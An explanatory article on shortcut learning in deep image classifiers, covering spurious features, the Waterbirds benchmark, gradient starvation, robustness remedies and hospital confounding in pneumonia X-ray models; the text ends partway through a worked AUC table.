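# Shortcut learning in deep classifiers, from dataset-wide cues to a single marked image

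## What a shortcut is and how reliance on it is measured

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of categories, such as cow or camel, or pneumonia or no pneumonia. A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that use millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect images that people have labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the sorting rule by hand.

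A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, which is a part of the image that correlates with a label in the training data without determining it. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. X-rays from one hospital may carry that hospital's marker, and that hospital may see sicker patients. The part of the image that determines the label, such as the cow itself or the diseased lung, is the core feature. A shortcut works on data like the training set and fails when the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label.

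Most research is on dataset-wide shortcuts, where a spurious feature appears in a large share of the training images or of the images in one class. Fewer studies cover rare spurious features, which appear in a handful of images, and unique features, which appear in exactly one, such as a patient's name accidentally left on a scan.

### What training minimises

For each image the network outputs a probability for every category. A loss function turns that output and the correct label into a single number, small when the correct label received a high probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability: a network that gives the right label 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 0.5 incurs 0.69. Training searches for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its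 label:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

This is empirical risk minimisation, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes as the standard training procedure. The formula doesn't take into account why an answer is correct. The label "cow" doesn't indicate which pixels justify it, so training favours any feature that lowers the average loss, whether core or spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that minimises its training error by classifying images of green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

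The network could still learn to use the animal itself, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives one account of why it often doesn't. Suppose 95 of 100 cows stand on grass. Once the network can label those 95 confidently from the grass alone, their loss is close to zero, and so is their gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update the weights. Those images then do little to push the network towards learning the shape of a cow. The five cows on sand still have a high loss, but the network can reduce it by fitting those five images individually.

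A network's reliance on a cue also depends on how easily it can extract that cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made artificial images containing a circle and a square, and controlled how reliably each shape's colour indicated the label. When both colours were right 90 per cent of the time, ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the larger shape. With the size ratio of circle to square fixed at four to one, it relied more on the circle even when the circle's colour was less reliable. Such a preference may not last through training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on coloured handwritten digits. It learned the shortcut, colour, almost at once, and only later came to rely mainly on the digit.

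### Why an ordinary test misses it

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real-world ones. Many later studies build on this definition.

The first half of that definition follows from how developers test. They usually shuffle their data, train on one part and hold out the rest for testing. The test images therefore come from the same source as the training images (statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). The cows in them also stand on grass, so a classifier that only detects grass passes the test.

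Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way but fell to chance accuracy once the shapes could appear anywhere. At least three rules solve the original problem: shape, location, and a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Accuracy on i.i.d. pictures cannot show which rule a network uses. An out-of-distribution test, whose images differ systematically from the training set, can reveal a shortcut only if it breaks the regularity the shortcut depends on. Randomising the size of the shapes would expose a network that counts white pixels, but one that uses location would still pass.

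From this they built a nested classification of decision rules. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on held-out images from the same source (the i.i.d. test), and these use "overfitting features." Shortcuts pass the i.i.d. test but fail on out-of-distribution images, while the intended rule works on both. They concede that the choice of intended rule depends on who is judging.

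### Coverage and predictivity

People may call a spurious feature "strong" because of its coverage or its predictivity, which are easy to confuse. Coverage is the fraction of training examples that carry the feature. Predictivity is how reliably the label follows when the feature is present. If $m$ of $n$ training images carry a feature, and $k$ of those $m$ have the label in question, coverage is $m/n$ and predictivity is $k/m$.

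The distinction has a precedent in work on text. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which a model reads an argument and picks which of two candidate sentences makes it hold. The rule of choosing the candidate containing "not" applied to 64 per cent of the data (its coverage) and gave the right answer in 61 per cent of those cases (its productivity). Both figures are modest, and "not" was only one of several such cues. The language model BERT, whose best score on the full task was 77 per cent, still reached 71 per cent when the researchers gave it only the two candidates, without the argument. When they added mirrored examples so that the cues favoured neither answer, its best score was 53 per cent.

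This example uses invented counts to show how far the two quantities can diverge. It has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from patients with a disease and 500 from patients without it. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that labels an image diseased if it has the feature and healthy otherwise.

| Spurious feature | Images with it | Of these, diseased | Coverage | Predictivity | Accuracy of the feature alone |
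|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scanner | 800 | 440 | 80% | 55% | 58.0% |
| Hospital marker | 400 | 360 | 40% | 90% | 82.0% |
| Pen mark | 3 | 3 | 0.3% | 100% | 50.3% |
| One patient's name | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 100% | 50.1% |

The name has the lowest coverage a feature can have. Its predictivity is perfect, but only because it appears on one image and one image has one label. A scratch or an odd crop found only on that image would also score 100 per cent. This perfect score is almost no evidence about the next patient with the same name, whereas 360 out of 400 is good evidence about the next scan from that hospital. Learning the name also barely reduces the average loss, because getting one image right lowers it by at most a thousandth of that image's own loss.

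The meaning of "predictivity" varies between authors. Hermann and colleagues use it for how often the feature alone gives the right label across all examples, which corresponds to the table's last column. By that measure, the name is barely better than chance. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) call coverage "spurious frequency" in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*.

### Measuring reliance

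Medical studies often report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives as the cut-off for calling a case diseased varies. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of diagnostic statistics, equates this area with the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier can reach a high AUC by relying on a shortcut. One that used only the hospital marker in the table would reach 0.82 on new scans from the same source, without any information about lungs.

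Average accuracy hides this kind of failure because few images contradict the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group (waterbirds on land, for example). In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they used hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. An ordinarily trained network scored 94.8 per cent on the test images overall and 41.1 per cent on its worst group.

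Worst-group accuracy can only be measured on a group of test images, and a feature found on one training image will normally appear on none of them, so the experimenter has to add it. Yang and colleagues compare accuracy on ordinary test images (a clean test) with accuracy on the same images after adding the spurious pattern to every one (a marked test). Since the core feature is still present, a drop suggests that the pattern is pulling predictions towards the label it had in training. Accuracy could also drop because the added pattern hides something or makes the picture strange, so a network trained with no marked images is a necessary comparison, and Yang and colleagues included one.

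Heatmaps are a more direct but weaker way to check for reliance on a shortcut. A heatmap colours the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. One common kind, the saliency map, takes the derivative of a category's score with respect to each pixel, so it highlights pixels where a small change would move the score. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, which covers medical imaging, notes that saliency maps do not distinguish pixels that support a category from those that count against it. A bright patch over a hospital marker is good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it does not show how many diagnoses would change if the marker were removed.

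All of these tools look for dependence on a feature. Memorisation is dependence on a particular training example, beyond what the other examples would have taught the model. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it by leaving the example out. For the $i$-th training example,

$$\text{memorisation}_i = p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is the probability that a network labels the example correctly after training on the whole dataset, and $p_i^{\text{without}}$ is the same probability when that example is left out of training. These are probabilities because training is partly random, for example in the starting weights. If 90 of 100 networks label an image correctly after training on it, and 20 of 100 do so after training without it, the memorisation value is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Retraining without each image in turn would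 take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained a few thousand networks on random 70 per cent samples of the data and, for a given image, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, about 32 per cent of the training images had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for removing a random set of the same size. Memorisation is therefore not a fault in itself. Some memorised images are mislabelled or very unusual, but others are the only example of a rare but genuine kind, and the network would be less accurate without them.

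The definition also does not specify which part of an image the network retained. Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* that a high value may reflect the whole picture or one detail of it.

### Unsettled terms

Researchers use the terms "spurious" and "shortcut" loosely. Hermann and colleagues call them largely synonymous, but say that "spurious" often refers to features that get into a badly constructed dataset by accident, and "shortcut" to features that a model easily comes to rely on. For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers to find out why researchers considered a correlation spurious. In 44 per cent of the papers the reason was that the correlation would not generalise, in 36 per cent that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28 per cent that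 it was harmful, and in 18 per cent that a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once). Only 4 per cent used the statistical definition of a spurious correlation as a non-causal one.

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which are in the model. A spurious correlation links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. It may hold in the world at large, as with cows and grass, or arise from how the sample was collected. A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. "Clever Hans behaviour" is another term for a shortcut, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to people's facial expressions. Steinmann and colleagues would reserve "confounder" for its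 causal meaning, a common cause of both the feature and the label.

Steinmann and colleagues also reject part of the definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024), which requires the spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. They object that a feature can correlate perfectly with the label in a dataset and still be spurious, because the strength of the correlation should not decide whether a feature is spurious. By the same principle, a weak correlation should not rule a feature out. In the table above, the correlation coefficient between the disease and the hospital marker is 0.65, and between the disease and the name it is 0.03. On this view, the name is still a spurious feature, and a network that used it would have taken a shortcut.

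Other definitions give a different answer. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, given the core feature, it carries further information about the label in training and none in deployment:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

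The symbol $\perp$ means statistical independence, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution the training images were drawn from, not the set of images itself. If stray names are equally likely to appear on scans of sick and healthy patients, a name carries no information about disease in that distribution. The link exists only in the thousand scans collected, so the first condition fails.

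A name that appears on only one training image does not fit easily into the classification by Geirhos and colleagues. In that classification, a shortcut feature helps on held-out images from the same source, but the name cannot help there because it does not appear on those images. An overfitting feature causes errors on held-out images, which the name does not do either. Hartley and colleagues call the risk "similar" to that of shortcuts, except that the dataset contains only a single spurious feature.

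A feature seen in only one image may be a small shortcut or something closer to memorisation. If it is a small shortcut, its effect should shrink steadily as the number of images containing it falls from hundreds to one, and whatever removes the hospital marker's influence should also remove the name's influence. If it is closer to memorisation, there is no reason to expect either result.

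## Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a popular benchmark for studying dataset-wide shortcuts. Each picture shows a bird against a background, and the background is the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues assembled the pictures themselves, so they knew the background of every image and could decide how often it matched the bird.

### Four unequal groups

The researchers began with the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, which come with the species and an outline of each bird. They classed seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from the Places collection. Water scenes showed ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes showed bamboo or broadleaf forest. The training set had 4,795 images in four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background,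 with 95 per cent of waterbirds on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature. The background is the spurious feature, and it has full coverage because every picture has one. Its predictivity is high but uneven. Landbirds appear in 98.4 per cent of the images with a land background, and waterbirds appear in 85.2 per cent of those with a water background. A rule based only on the background would label 95.0 per cent of the training images correctly but get every image in the two mismatched groups wrong.

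Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, on these images. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a step called pretraining. After 300 passes through the data, it labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent on its worst group.

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the training images, so a network could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that even the rarest combination has enough images to measure accuracy. The 97.3 per cent is an average weighted to match the proportions of the training set.

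Still, a rule that used only the background would get zero, so a network that gets 60 per cent must also use the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that the network's score for a picture is close to its score for the bird alone plus its score for the background alone. For a gull in a forest, the bird raises the score for "waterbird", the trees lower it, and the larger effect decides the answer.

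### Why networks pick up the background first

Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training after a single pass through the data. Average test accuracy was already 93.8 per cent, but accuracy on the worst group was 6.7 per cent, close to what the background-only rule would give. The mix of birds may explain part of this gap, since 77 per cent of the training images show landbirds and, when the evidence is weak, a network will tend to predict "landbird". But the gap also fits a wider pattern in which networks learn simple features before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them.

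In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature's axis, it needs four.

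In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple coordinate and as many as 249 complex ones, any of which was enough to determine the label. To find out which coordinates a network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values between examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. The networks did no better than guessing when the simple coordinate was shuffled, but their accuracy didn't change when all the complex ones were shuffled at once.

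Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They stacked a handwritten digit (0 or 1) on top of a photograph of a vehicle (car or truck), always pairing each digit with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, though they could have used the vehicle. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use.

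A further experiment is closer to Waterbirds, because the simple coordinate matched the label only 95 per cent of the time, while each complex one always did. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95 per cent on ordinary test data. Without that coordinate, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100 per cent, so relying on the simple coordinate lowered accuracy even on data from the same source. The networks that relied on it still classified 98 to 99.9 per cent of the training examples correctly, which suggests that they fitted most of the exceptions one by one, much as the ResNet-50 fitted its 56 waterbirds on land.

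These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real spurious features are simple. Hermann and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely on backgrounds because scenery usually fills more of the picture than the object does. In their experiments with circles and squares, models favored the larger shape. They also found, on synthetic data, that the preference for an easily extracted feature grew with the number of layers and was weak in purely linear models.

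### Gradient starvation

A preference for simple features explains why a network learns the background early, but not why it then fails to learn the bird properly over 300 passes through the data. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea into a general account of why networks neglect useful features.

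Gradient starvation is what kept the network from learning the shape of a cow in the earlier example of cows on grass. The loss function shows how strong the effect is. Let $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $f$ be the network's score, positive when it favours "waterbird". The cross-entropy loss on one image, and the size of its derivative with respect to the score, are

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-yf}\right), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{yf}} = 1 - p$$

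where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Every weight change that an image causes is proportional to $1-p$. An image with $p = 0.5$ has a factor of 0.5, and one with $p = 0.99$ has a factor of 0.01, whichever feature produced the confidence.

A rough calculation with the Waterbirds counts shows how much this matters. It treats both kinds of bird alike.

1. At the start $p$ is about 0.5 everywhere, so the factors of the 4,795 images add up to about 2,398.
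2. Suppose the network now learns only the background and trusts it with confidence $c$. The 4,555 matched images then have $p = c$, and the 240 mismatched ones have $p = 1-c$.
3. Raising $c$ lowers the loss on matched images and raises it on mismatched ones. The two effects balance when $4{,}555(1-c) = 240c$, which gives a confidence of 95 per cent.
4. At that point the factors add up to about 456, or 19 per cent of the starting value. This is all that remains to drive the learning of the bird, and half of it comes from the 240 mismatched images.
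5. If the network fits those 240 individually, their factors shrink too. The counterweight to the background then disappears, and $c$ can rise further.

If only one image in a hundred were mismatched, the figure in step 4 would be 4 per cent instead of 19.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved a formal version. They assumed a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights, and they considered two categories and two features that overlap slightly across the training examples. Each feature has a strength $s$ in the training data, and $z^*$ is the trained network's final response to it. If the first feature is the stronger one, then

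$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0$$

In Waterbirds terms, the stronger the background, the weaker the network's final response to the bird. The effect depends on the overlap, because when each feature belongs to a single training example, the equations separate and no feature affects another. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes how well a feature predicts the label with how easily a network can extract it.

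### A proof for the XOR problem

Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem covers networks that behave almost linearly. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a result for a small nonlinear network trained with the usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples.

Each example is a list of $d$ values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither value alone gives any information about the label. The third value, the shortcut, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and a network can read it directly. The remaining values are noise.

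Early in training, both features grow, but the shortcut starts well ahead and grows exponentially. The network soon relies on the shortcut alone and classifies most examples correctly and confidently. Those examples then produce little gradient, so the shortcut grows more slowly and the XOR feature, which needs that gradient, almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as $d$ increases, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut is right and zero where it is wrong. This holds even after the network has trained on as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

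The proof applies to a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The network must start with small weights and train on a large batch of fresh examples at every step. Most importantly, the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. In Waterbirds the share is fixed at 5 per cent. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron. When the share was large enough, the simulated network did learn XOR later in training, but it used a separate set of neurons and the shortcut stayed.

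Because the model in the theorem sees fresh examples at every step, it also cannot memorise individual exceptions, whereas the ResNet-50 could have memorised its 56 waterbirds on land. The theorem therefore shows that a shortcut can keep a model from learning the core feature even without memorisation. In Waterbirds, the shortcut and memorisation may both contribute to this failure.

### Remedies that use the groups

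In an average over 4,795 images, 56 count for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the remedy that Sagawa and colleagues studied, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of four groups and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplies each image's update by its group's weight.

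With default settings, group DRO reached only 76.9 per cent accuracy on the worst group. A ResNet-50 can fit every training image, which brings even the largest group loss close to zero and leaves group DRO nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly and raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6 per cent. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3 per cent, because a network that cannot fit every image can keep its average loss low while doing badly on the smallest group.

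They then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant, because performance drops more between training and test on small groups. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.5 per cent with this term, and 91.4 after a wider search over settings. Average accuracy was then 93.5 per cent, against 97.0 for ordinary training. Showing the network all four groups equally often gave 88.0 per cent on the worst group, so most of the gain came from knowing the groups rather than from the particular formula.

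Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, does not need group labels on the training images. It trains a first network for a few passes and identifies the training images that still have a high loss. It then trains a second network on data in which those images are repeated many times. The idea is that a briefly trained network will have learned little besides the background, so its errors will mostly be mismatched images. The result for ordinary training after one pass supports this for Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues list the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds as 86.7 per cent. Choosing the settings, such as how long to train the first network, still requires a validation set (images that developers hold back for such decisions) with group labels.

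Kirichenko and colleagues' own method replaces only the last layer of an image network. The earlier layers turn pixels into a list of numbers, or features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those features to produce the score. The researchers trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one on a small set with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, and average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2.

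The small set came from the validation images, because reusing training images worked less well. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that the validation set has 1,199 images. As in the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training set, about 140 of the images show waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the whole training set. Group DRO used these images only to choose settings, so the 1.5-point lead over group DRO may come partly from the extra examples.

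### Did the network learn the bird?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude from this result that ordinary training teaches the network what the birds look like, but that the last layer gives the background too much weight. If so, gradient starvation is less complete than one might expect from the theory.

The idea was tested by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on different datasets.

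| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images with birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched images recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as one trained on birds alone. This is strong evidence that it had the features it needed. But all these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many species of bird, so they may have learned those features during pretraining.

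Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second test without pretraining, on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the lower picture in 95 or 99 per cent of training examples, a new last layer could recover the lower picture almost perfectly. When the match was 100 per cent, the network's own worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer still did well if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It did not do well if the lower picture was a car or truck, which was much harder to learn, because the network had not learned it well enough for a new last layer to recover. The two teams' findings are compatible, since Shah and colleagues measured which features a network uses, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured which it could use with a new last layer.

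Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked at where in the network the damage occurs. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks, with the last layer as the sixth. They trained some blocks on clean images, which had random backgrounds, and the others on skewed images, where the background was random in one image in 128 and matched the bird in the rest. A ResNet-18 trained entirely on skewed images had an error rate of 18.2 per cent on clean test images, compared with 2.1 per cent for one trained entirely on clean images.

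Training only the last layer on clean images removed 67 to 80 per cent of this extra error, depending on the kind of network. For the ResNet-18 it removed 67 per cent, leaving about 5 of the 16 extra points. Most of the remainder arose in the block just before the last layer, which had lost some of the information about the bird. Training the last layer on skewed images did almost no harm if all the earlier blocks had learned from clean ones. The shortcut therefore also depends on the earlier blocks, which have to pick out the background before the last layer can give it too much weight.

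These experiments support a limited version of the claim. A pretrained network on Waterbirds learns the bird, and most of its errors come from giving the background too much weight. But its features lack some of the information about the bird, and a new last layer cannot recover it. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that both Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining rest on assumptions about what networks learn that nobody has yet justified in theory. In their own theorem, with very few exceptions, the network never learns the core feature.

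### Training that does not let the gradient fade

If confident answers stop the learning, another approach is to prevent the confidence. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2$ for each image, where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The network can no longer push $p$ close to 1 using one feature, so the matched images keep contributing to the gradient. They did not report results on Waterbirds, but on the CelebA hair-colour task a variant raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent without group labels in training, while average accuracy fell by three points.

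The network still learns the spurious feature under this method. Pezeshki and colleagues explain why that can be acceptable with the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. It is fine for a reader to notice the arrows, as long as they also learn chess.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports a more radical change. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, while a generative classifier learns the probability of an image given a label, $p(x \mid y)$. It then chooses the label that makes the image most probable, allowing for how common each label is. For images, the researchers used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise. To classify an image, they add noise to it, have the model remove the noise once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird", and pick the label with the smaller error.

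A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it cannot rely on the background alone. In a test of this idea on a set of online comments, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished for an ordinary classifier but rose slightly for a generative one.

The generative classifier scored 79.4 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds, against 32.2 per cent for ordinary training. All the networks started from random weights, and the researchers chose settings without group labels. The generative model had 395 million weights and the ResNet-50 had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better than small ones.

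The advantage was smaller on CelebA, where the generative classifier reached 69.4 per cent on the worst group, compared with 68.9 per cent for an ordinary network trained with equal numbers from each class. In a simplified mathematical setting, generative classifiers did worse than ordinary ones when the core feature was noisy. They are also slow, since classifying one picture takes many runs of the model for every possible label, and the researchers say this takes too much computation to be practical at present.

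### What each remedy has to know

The next table collects the Waterbirds results. The rows with random starting weights all come from the generative-classifier study.

| Method | Starting weights | Worst-group accuracy | What developers must know about the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ImageNet | 60.0% to 74.9% | Nothing |
| Group DRO | ImageNet | 91.4% | The background of every training and validation image |
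| Just Train Twice | ImageNet | 86.7% | The background of every validation image, to choose settings |
| Last-layer retraining | ImageNet | 92.9% | The background of every validation image, to fit the last layer and choose settings |
| Ordinary training | Random | 32.2% | Nothing |
| Just Train Twice | Random | 32.9% | Nothing |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by class only | Random | 31.6% | Nothing |
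| Generative classifier | Random | 79.4% | Nothing |

Without group labels or pretraining, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining gained almost nothing over ordinary training. The comparison removes both at once, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The poor result for last-layer retraining is unsurprising, because balancing the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds still leaves 95 per cent of each on the usual background, and so the background still predicts the label when the new last layer is trained.

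This is also a weakness of the benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set to compare methods fairly, but they warn that in practice a validation set would usually be a random part of the available data. It would then be as skewed as the training set, making it harder to choose good settings. The generative-classifier study goes further and argues that developers cannot realistically know in advance which correlation will fail. Waterbirds has one spurious feature with two values, recorded for every image, so a high score shows that a method can remove a shortcut that someone has already found and labelled.

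Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues gave it the attribute "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct groups and 37.8 per cent for ordinary training. But developers still have to suspect the right kind of feature, and some images have to break the pattern. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, two of the four groups would be empty, and group DRO would have no mismatched images to learn from. Last-layer retraining could still help if developers found such images elsewhere.

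## Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

Sagawa and colleagues chose how often the background matched the bird in Waterbirds. Similar correlations arise unplanned when developers pool X-rays from several hospitals. The hospital becomes a spurious feature with full coverage, since every X-ray comes from some hospital, and it predicts the label whenever some hospitals have sicker patients than others.

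In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
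| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays labelled pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's patients were sicker than Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. But the labels also differed. Software extracted Mount Sinai's labels from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

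The researchers trained three versions of DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. The table gives each version's AUC on new X-rays.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

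An internal test uses new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an external test uses X-rays from elsewhere. External results were significantly worse in three of the five comparisons. Within each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals' X-rays did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. On the mixture, however, it scored 0.931, far better than either single-hospital network. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's average pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same mixture.

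### Why the hospital predicts the disease

The hospital affects the image through its scanners, its markers and how it processes and stores files. It also affects the label, through the patients it admits and how it records diagnoses, so it is a confounder in the strict causal sense. A network that can identify the hospital from the image learns something about the chance of disease without using the lungs.

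In a hypothetical example, hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 3,000, 30 of which show pneumonia. A model that uses only the hospital gives every patient at A the same score, which is higher than the score it gives every patient at B. Its AUC is the fraction of sick-healthy pairs that it ranks correctly, with ties counting as half.

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Share of pairs | Ranking |
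|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 891,000 | 73.6% | Right |
| A | A | 210,000 | 17.3% | Tie |
| B | B | 89,100 | 7.4% | Tie |
| B | A | 21,000 | 1.7% | Wrong |

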